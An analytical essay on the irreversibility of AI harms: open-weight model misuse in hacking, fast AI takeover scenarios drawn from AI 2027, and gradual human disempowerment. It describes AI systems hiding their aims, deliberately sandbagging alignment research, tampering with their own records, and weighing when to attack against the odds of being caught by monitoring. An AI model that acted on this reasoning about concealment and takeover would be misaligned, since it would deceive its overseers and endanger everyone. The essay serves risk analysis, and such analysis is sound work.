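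People can also improve a published model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from additional training. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the new version more than doubled the old one's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and that this ability developed faster than the company expected. Others can also train GLM-5.2 further, though few have Z.ai's data, computers or staff.

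Better tools can have a similar effect. A model that only answers questions becomes more useful to a criminal once someone connects it to a search engine, a place to run programs and a record of what it has already tried. Criminals also need time to prepare. A gang that wants to extort a hospital has to choose one, find a way in and arrange to collect the ransom.

Harm may never follow the release of a model's weights, because a published model generally does harm only if somebody uses it harmfully. Agents that can copy themselves might be an exception. By contrast, an ice sheet that is committed to melting will raise the sea level whatever anyone wants.

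Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious attack using the model in the first year after its release. If the chance stays at 20% each year until an attack happens, the harm is only delayed, because an attack is 89% likely within ten years and practically certain eventually. If defenders instead fix the flaws that the model can find, so that the chance halves every year, the chance that an attack ever happens is only about 35%.

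Three years without harm would hardly show which case is real, since they would occur 51% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second. Yet the chance of harm still to come would be near 100% in the first and about 5% in the second. So a company that defends its next release by pointing to three harmless years after the last one has rather weak evidence.

### The warning before a release

People often learn what open models will be able to do before those models exist, because closed models usually have the same capabilities earlier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests into one score.

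AISI compared hacking skills specifically. In July it reported a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, while through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. It used short tasks that each tested one skill, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Closed model | Open model with similar results | Test | Lag |
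|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, about April 2026 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated attack | Just under 7 months |

AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

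A bank's security team that tested its systems with Opus 4.6 in February could learn roughly what an attacker would be able to do with GLM-5.2 in June. The team could fix the weak points, and governments could still try to persuade Z.ai not to release the weights. Because this four-month warning comes before commitment, it is more useful than a warning of the same length afterwards.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would appear between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump, and by October they apparently had not. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on hacking.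 Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the closed models it matches probably date from January or February, before the jump.

Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than two leading American models on a test of finding known software flaws. A security team that relied on the average lag would have had no warning of that skill.

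The estimates also depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag of four months measured on public tests might really be seven or eight.

The lag can also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Chinese models, many of which are open, could fall as much as nine months behind, because the United States is tightening access to advanced chips and American companies are making it harder to train other models on their models' answers. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world, came out only 64 days after a closed model with a similar score. That figure is from a count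 by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

Defenders cannot count on having time to prepare after a model's weights are released. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they may publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the corrected code and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

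Epoch AI published this result on 29 October, about two months after Z.ai released the weights. A criminal could have made the same discovery on the day of the release. Publication came too late to keep the model from criminals, but the result was still useful to software companies, which could send out updates sooner.

### The dispute over added risk

Openness also helps defenders. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity.

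Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders. A browser company with a large security team can use an open model to find and fix its own flaws, but a small hospital with old equipment may gain nothing from the model and face better-equipped attackers.

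Outside researchers can also examine an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow, and AISI's own Model Transparency team uses weights for some of its work. Users can run the model without sending private data to another company, and no supplier can take it away. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models, which have almost no commercial market.

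Xinhua adds that closed models concentrate the benefits of AI in a few companies and countries. It is a state news agency in the country that leads in open models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the concern is reasonable. If three companies ran every capable model, a government that controlled them could decide what everyone else's AI was allowed to do.

Supporters of openness also argue that one more release adds little to what criminals can already get from other models, search engines and textbooks. In 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning to recommend that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them.

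The argument is persuasive when a similar model is already available or about to appear. Open releases continued after the beginning of October 2026. Besides Meta and Moonshot, DeepSeek published an updated V4.1 Flash (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). Nvidia and Reflection also released open models (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*), and Amazon presented its first open model in early December (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*). If any one of these companies had withheld its model, a criminal could probably have used another's.

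However, small additions build up. If ten releases each make criminals 10% more capable than the one before, criminals end up about 2.6 times as capable, even though each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. A closed model with the same abilities is a poor baseline for judging how much risk an open release adds, because the closed model's developer can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. The first open model to offer a dangerous ability therefore adds much more risk than the fifth.

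In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial testing whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The 153 novices attempted the work either with or without help from mid-2025 AI models, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the trial's main measure.

This counts against the claim that those models could turn a beginner into a competent biologist, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose 4 out of 75 people complete a difficult procedure without AI and 8 out of 75 complete it with AI. AI might have doubled the success rate, but a difference of four people could easily be chance. A trial of novices also does not measure how much AI helps someone who already has a biology degree.

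Open models lag closed ones by about four months, so they reached the general level of mid-2025 closed models around the end of that year. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about open models from that time, but much less so about those published a year later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%, and that they were increasingly able to help with laboratory work in real time. Good answers are evidently not enough to make a novice skilled at laboratory work, but live help with each mistake might bring them closer.

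Most open releases so far have probably added little biological risk. The Firefox result is a reason to expect more risk from hacking, though Epoch AI measured what GLM-5.3 could do, not how much damage anyone had done with it.

### Filtering and staged release

If users can train refusals away, a developer could try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering documents on dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models whose safeguards were added only after the main training. But they could still use the information if someone included it in the prompt.

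Filtering training data makes misuse harder, so it may lengthen the delay before harm, or prevent the harm if the misuser gives up. A model can still help a doctor or a chemist without being trained on most of what is known about dangerous viruses. Filtering seems less promising for hacking, because a model that repairs software has to detect the same flaws that an attacker would exploit.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models would protect ordinary users and the businesses that build on them. They would do less to stop criminals, who can choose the least safe model available, including any that companies have already published.

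A developer can also release a model in stages. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

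Two weeks is long enough to fix a flaw that a partner has already found, but not long enough for a hospital to replace its old machines. It is also much shorter than the four to seven months of warning from closed models. A staged release would reduce the risk far more if the developer were prepared to cancel it after a bad test result. Otherwise, it only delays commitment from mid-August to the end of the month.

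Companies sometimes keep a model closed after publishing earlier ones. Alibaba promised in August to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but in November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model with no announced plan to open it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed, partly for security reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

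The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that would make staged release routine. American companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. To get it, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

For now, governments leave most of these decisions to the companies. The White House has a voluntary scheme for testing advanced closed models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing advanced models abroad, but Brand and Lambert note that open-source technology would be approved automatically.

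### Published weights and committed ice

Scientists can say fairly confidently that losing an ice sheet will raise sea levels, but they may be unable to say when the loss became unavoidable. With open weights, the release date is public, but nobody knows how much harm will follow. The irreversibility is mostly passive in both cases. Copies of the weights, for example, remain on people's disks without anyone having to defend them.

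A port can plan for a sea that rises 30 centimetres per century, but the hospital has no such figure to plan with, because the first attack could come on the day of release, in five years or never. People also have much more influence over the delay between release and attack than over the rise of the sea. If software companies use the months before a release to repair enough flaws, criminals using an old model may find very little left to exploit, whereas building walls does not lower the sea. But criminals can shorten the delay by improving their tools and looking for the hospital with the weakest defences.

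Even when the delay between closed and open models is known, it helps more against some harms than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Preparing for a new disease means stockpiling masks, training staff and building vaccine factories, and a country that starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in biology may have only about four months before an open model has the same ability.

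## Fast AI takeover scenarios

In a takeover, unlike in most misuse of published models, an AI system acts against people on its own and works to keep them from undoing the result. Some writers on AI risk fear that people would lose their last chance to prevent a takeover only days or hours before the AI killed them. People would then have no time to prepare, whereas a port can prepare for a rising sea.

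### The argument for a sudden takeover

The argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so that years of progress happen in months.
2. One system becomes powerful enough to defeat everyone else.
3. It hides its aims until it can win.
4. Once it has won, nobody can reverse the outcome.

Two terms used in fast takeover scenarios come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A treacherous turn happens when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong and attacks. A weak AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers does best by cooperating, because they would otherwise retrain it or switch it off.

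This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a trustworthy AI and an AI that is hiding its aims would each pass a safety test 99% of the time, repeating the test cannot tell a company which one it has built.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to keep working once it is strong enough to do so. If the methods failed then, nobody would survive to correct them, as engineers can after a bridge collapses. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

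None of this shows how soon the deaths would follow the loss of control, because a system that nobody could defeat might still wait years before killing anyone.

### When people lose control in *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, does include such a wait. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 with two endings, and in the one they found more plausible, almost everyone dies.

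By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research and thinks about 50 times as fast. Its training rewarded success more reliably than honesty, and it has developed goals nobody intended. It secretly does some of its alignment research badly and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals.

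The company's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4 when adding random noise to it makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to fail. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is not conclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

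The successor, Agent-5, soon becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. In December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it continues to cooperate. The scenario calls this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

During 2028, Agent-5 gains almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers, and the United States and China build robot factories under the direction of their AIs. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace these AIs with a shared one, which inherits the harmful goals of both. By the end of that year, everyone knows the AI could overpower them, but it has cured most diseases and ended poverty, and people trust it more every week.

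In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers them with a chemical spray.

| Event | Date | Time until most people die |
|---|---|---|
| The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | October 2027 | More than two and a half years |
| People lose their last plausible chance of control | December 2027 | About two and a half years |
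| Everyone knows the AI could overpower them | Late 2029 | Roughly six months |
| The AI releases the infections | Mid-2030 | Not stated, presumably weeks |
| The AI triggers the infections | Mid-2030 | Hours |

The delay after commitment is about two and a half years (second row). People who describe the takeover as sudden are referring to the duration of the attack, which is given in the last two rows.

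People in the scenario get no use out of those years because they do not learn until the last hours that there will be a fight. About three months before commitment, while they could still switch Agent-4 off, they already have evidence that its goals are hostile. By late 2029 they also know that they would lose a fight.

Even if they knew, preparing would be much harder than preparing for a flood. People can escape a flood by moving inland, but in the scenario drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Visible preparations might also lead the AI to attack sooner.

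However, commitment in December 2027 seems to depend on people staying deceived. In early 2028, human workers are still building the robot factories, and Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions. If people had proof of Agent-5's aims, they might stop work and cut the power to its data centres. If the interventions include everything a fully informed public could do, commitment might come only when robots can replace those workers, perhaps in 2029. The delay between commitment and realization would then be about a year or less.

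### Why an AI might wait

In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *50*), co-author Eli Lifland said that the AIs in the scenario are "not in a rush" and first make sure they can survive without people. An AI that killed its workers before it had robots to run the power stations and replace broken chips might not last long. In the AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario, the AIs also attack once there are enough robots.

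Lifland also explained why Agent-4 does not escape from the company. Most of the world's advanced chips belong to a few leading companies, so an escaped AI would have little computing power and would risk being caught. An AI that stays and seems trustworthy can gain influence over the company, and then over the government.

An AI that waits to attack risks being discovered. Suppose it would have a 90% chance of winning if it attacked today and a 99% chance if it first spent a year building robots. If there is a 5% chance that people discover its aims during that year and shut it down, waiting gives it a 94% chance overall, so it should wait. If the chance of discovery is 20%, waiting gives it only a 79% chance, so it should attack today. Better monitoring would thus lower the AI's chance of winning from 94% to 90%, but it would also lead the AI to attack a year earlier.

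A rival can have the same effect as monitoring. If another company is about to build a stronger AI with different goals, the first AI may lose its chance by waiting. Lifland thinks an early escape makes the most sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor, since it will lose its influence anyway. He also mentions another author's scenario, in which an AI releases a deadly disease while it still depends on people and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it.

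In a fast takeover, commitment and catastrophe could coincide. Suppose an AI can win only by surprise, by releasing a disease. The day before the attack, the outcome is not yet committed, because anyone who knew the plan could still switch the AI off. A day later, the disease is spreading and it is too late. The delay between commitment and catastrophe is a few days at most, however long the AI had been planning.

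### Longer tasks and faster research

The scenario's dates depend heavily on how quickly AI improves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. METR determines the length of each task by timing skilled people on it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. When *AI 2027* came out, METR's figure for the recent period was four months. These differences compound quickly. Here is what happens over two years to an AI that starts with a time horizon of two working days:

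| Doubling time | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About a month of work |
| 4 months | About six months of work |
| 3 months | About two years of work |

Chan and colleagues say that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take a person several months, though they call such extrapolations tentative. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people inside the industry now share this concern.

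Their paper also cites internal company figures. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

That is a very rapid rise, but its effect on speed is still modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come when automation was nearly complete, which is also when people would have the least time to react.

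It is unclear how soon that will happen. Chan and colleagues note that models that do well on benchmarks do not always make real work more productive. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Once AI does all the research, better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which produces still better AI. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues model the balance between these two effects with one equation:

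dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A larger λ means extra labour helps more, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If research is fully automated, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, its growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if β is larger.

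Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated both numbers from the history of three areas of AI research. Their estimates averaged 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling in software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take around 17 months, after which what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

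The estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the range includes values at which progress would slow down. If each doubling took 20% longer than the last, the same nine doublings would take nearly eight years. The estimates may be too high because computing power was also growing fast during the period they cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. But they may be too low because most leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training.

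The calculation also ignores any shortage of chips for experiments. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. If its models were as good as expert researchers, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million of them. But if they had to share too few chips for their experiments, they might not make progress much faster than a far smaller group. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they do, since researchers can already learn a good deal about large models from small ones.

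*AI 2027* allows for some bottlenecks in AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its software research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI.

Training time may also be an obstacle, because a large run can take three months or more. Developers may avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

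The feedback is apparently not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis by Tom Cunningham and others as evidence for this, but add that newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level. Today's productivity is therefore a good reason to doubt that the explosion has begun, but a weaker reason to think it is many years away.

### A lead of two months

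Faster research makes a decisive advantage more likely because it turns a lead of a few months into a large technological lead. A company that is two months ahead today has a slightly better product. In September 2027, OpenBrain's software research goes about 50 times as fast as it would without AI, so a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of progress at the normal rate.

The lead is worth less if the research soon reaches physical limits, because the rival then catches up. The lead also has to be useful outside the data centre. Chan and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it still had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. Its lead would also matter less in fields where defence is easier than attack.

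Because several companies were at a similar stage of AI development in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which two American rivals are one month behind OpenBrain. A company with a trustworthy AI system could use it to watch for hostile ones, which would make concealment harder.

Competition between AIs protects people only if at least one of the AIs is on their side. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals, yet they reach an agreement that harms humanity. Such an agreement might involve only a few parties. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of one to three AIs, so that about ten minds would make almost every decision.

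### Chips, power and factories

Chips, power stations and factories take years to build. This is only a partial reason to doubt that AI research could advance quickly, because better software can run on existing chips. It is a much stronger reason to doubt a fast takeover, at least by an AI that needs robots before it can do without people.

According to *AI 2027*, a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. *AI 2027* assumes that a fully robotic economy would double in size about once a year, and somewhat faster if it could trade with people. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

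Suppose an AI needs a robot industry 16 times as large as the one it has when people lose control. That requires four doublings, which would take four years at one doubling a year, or eight months at one every two months. Slow industrial growth can therefore lengthen the delay between commitment and takeover without preventing the takeover. It might also postpone commitment itself, because people who still build the robots and run the power stations can refuse to continue.

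### Forecasts since *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a faster timeline than its authors expected. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by publication Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. The other authors expected it later still, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The authors also thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years.

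The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it projected less acceleration before that point. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI was already starting to improve itself, although no company had fully automated its research. His group's newer scenario assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody slowed down, a date he considered rather late.

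In November 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes the update as one of several reactions to a METR report from inside Anthropic. Another came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

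thezvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could pass the point of no return that year, and he warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, as well as plans that need more time.

This seems sensible, since one group of forecasters moved its dates back by years and then forward again, all in less than two years. The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is much stronger than it was in April 2025, but still too weak to predict the year in which people might lose control.

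### What a near-coincidence requires

A sudden catastrophe does not require an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI improves slowly for thirty years, and then a system that everyone trusts kills most people in a day. People could have switched it off until that morning, so the delay between commitment and realization is less than a day. In *AI 2027*, progress is extremely fast, yet the delay is two and a half years. The speed of research mostly affects how long people have before commitment and how likely one system is to get far ahead.

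For commitment and realization to nearly coincide, an AI must be able to win before people respond and must gain little by waiting. People must also have left it running. Perfect concealment would explain why they did, but it isn't necessary. In *AI 2027*, the committee has seen the warning signs but takes the risk because a rival is close behind. Some concealment is plausible, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own records. *AI 2027* also says that its story would be considerably more hopeful if advanced AIs still reasoned in English that people could read.

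Making a sudden victory permanent is harder. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish failing to stop a catastrophe from failing to recover from it, and argue that each needs its own evidence. An attack that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million alive, in many places. If the AI's power stations then broke down because nobody repaired them, the survivors might eventually rebuild.

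In *AI 2027*, robots close off that possibility by maintaining the AI's equipment and hunting down the survivors. But those robots take years to build, which is why the scenario has a long delay. An AI that attacks early is less likely to win permanently, unless it can build robots much faster than people build cars or force the survivors to work for it. It is therefore easier to imagine commitment and realization nearly coinciding for mass death than for human extinction.

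In either case, people would have to do almost all useful work before commitment. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to pause automated AI research in particular data centres, and warn that some safeguards take years to establish. In *AI 2027*, only about three months pass between the first serious evidence against Agent-4 and the last plausible chance to stop it. If a law allowing such a pause took two years to pass and put into effect, legislators would have had to start on it by the end of 2025, based only on a forecast.

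## Gradual loss of human control

People could also lose control of their future without any AI attacking them. They might hand over one task after another to AI systems, each for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back. This is the closest AI counterpart to slow climate change, because the danger builds from many small additions and nobody can easily say which one was too many.

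Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He worried that AI would get very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, at the expense of what they care about. For example, city officials may want less crime but can only count reported crimes. An AI told to lower that number might prevent burglaries, or it might discourage victims from reporting them if that were easier. At first people would notice and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and eventually millions of systems pursuing their own targets would resist any major attempt to fix the problem. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, so there may be no moment when most of them agree that something has gone wrong.

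His scenario can end quietly or in a sudden collapse. In the collapse, some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and a war or natural disaster could then set off such a failure. Later writers developed versions of both endings in which no AI has to seek influence.

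### Many small disruptions and one shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe in one abrupt event, such as a takeover. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller harms such as fraud, surveillance and unemployment gradually weaken society, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually treat these smaller harms as separate from existential risk, which Kasirzadeh thinks leaves a blind spot.

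She treats both hypotheses as disturbances that spread through connected systems, mainly the economy, politics and the military. In the decisive case, the disturbance has a single source and reaches almost every system, and nothing is strong enough to counteract it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each cause a local disturbance that reaches only some of the others, but these disturbances can strengthen one another. If a government increases surveillance, for instance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Society may partly recover along the way, but each round leaves it less able to absorb the next.

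Her worked scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made it hard to know what to believe, and criminals can break into networks through household fridges. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments cannot organise a joint response, partly because so few people trust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

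The cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so the scenario does not show how much of the collapse results from the earlier erosion. A modest shock that brought down the same society, such as a local blackout, would illustrate the hypothesis better.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly. This comparison works well. She also applies the idea of a tipping point to society, citing Lenton's 2008 work, but this comparison is harder to apply. Climate scientists can state a threshold in degrees or sverdrups, while she leaves the values of her thresholds to other research and does not propose a single quantity to measure.

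It is also hard to give such a collapse a date of commitment. Suppose that rebuilding society's resilience would take five years, and that a shock too large for it to survive could come in any of them:

| Yearly chance of a shock that society cannot survive | Chance of one before the repairs are finished |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 97% |

A society can move down this table even if shocks don't become more common, because smaller shocks can become fatal as it weakens. In the last row, collapse is nearly certain although nothing has happened yet. Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack the tipping point, but by then it may have been too late for years. Most people would find out only when the power went out, after the time they could have used to prepare had passed.

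### Why governments and companies need people

A government that mistreats its population takes a risk, because it needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. A company needs workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need, along with explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, keeps economies, cultures and states responsive to people. As AI takes over the work, the need weakens, even if no AI is hostile.

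In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose most of their influence over what companies make. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 6%, a company might earn more by supplying data centres than by supplying families. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and companies could adjust this material to exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, a state that collected its taxes from AI companies and used AI officials and police would have less to fear from angry citizens.

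*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the output of AI, compares this situation to a country that depends on oil revenue. The government gets its money from oil instead of from its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. The paper goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both states spend a good deal on their citizens but give them little say in government, which may be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

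They expect decline in one area to speed up decline in the others. Suppose a city replaces its bus drivers with AI. The drivers' union loses its members and the money it spent supporting candidates, so the next council has less reason to oppose automation in schools and care homes. The local newspaper, which depended on readers with wages, closes. Residents then get their news from an AI service that sells advertising to the companies behind the automation, and fewer of them hear any argument against further automation.

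Humanity could gradually lose control without anyone choosing that outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the loss as a build-up of local and often rational decisions to delegate, and points out that humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes on whether to keep using a dangerous system, whereas in a gradual loss of control, thousands of councils, hospitals and companies would each make a much smaller decision.

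### When people could no longer recover control

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment requires both having little influence and having no realistic means of restoring it. In this scenario, commitment comes when people can no longer prevent permanent disempowerment.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) proposes a similar "reversibility threshold" for human skills, beyond which ordinary institutions cannot rebuild what they have lost. Suppose a tax office dismisses everyone who can audit a company without AI. It could hire them back a year later, but after thirty years most of them would have retired, and the office would have to spend a decade training replacements to do work its AI already does faster. The office could still train them, but no finance minister would want to pay for it. The paper leaves the location of the threshold as a research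 question.

Commitment could easily go unnoticed because people would keep their formal roles. The same minister would still sign the budget, for example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. Christiano imagines military leaders who discover the loss only when they give an order and the automated forces ignore it. Safeguards could also hide the change. A hospital might open an office where patients can appeal an AI's decisions, then cite it as a reason to let the AI decide more, even if appeals almost never succeed.

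Losing a say in how one's country works is a harm in itself, and much of that harm happens before commitment, as with the death of coral. Material harm may come decades later or never, since people might stay numerous and prosperous without having any influence. Unless material harm comes, most of them may see little reason to complain.

Even a long delay between commitment and realization might be of little use. If West Antarctica's ice is doomed, residents of a port can still elect a council that raises taxes and builds a sea wall, because melting ice does not make the council stop listening to them. In gradual disempowerment, people also lose their government's willingness to listen. *Position* therefore argues that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens.

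People would have their best chance to prepare while they could still withhold something others need, such as their labor. A train drivers' union can demand a law that guarantees its members' pensions, but once trains are automated, it would have no leverage to keep that law in place. A village with its own farms and power station would be better off than most, as long as nobody more powerful wanted its land.

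### Ownership, votes and resistance

People might keep their legal rights even if nobody needed their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries support them because they vote, own property and have a legal claim to their pensions. If people owned the AI companies and could vote out governments that ignored them, they might live like pensioners.

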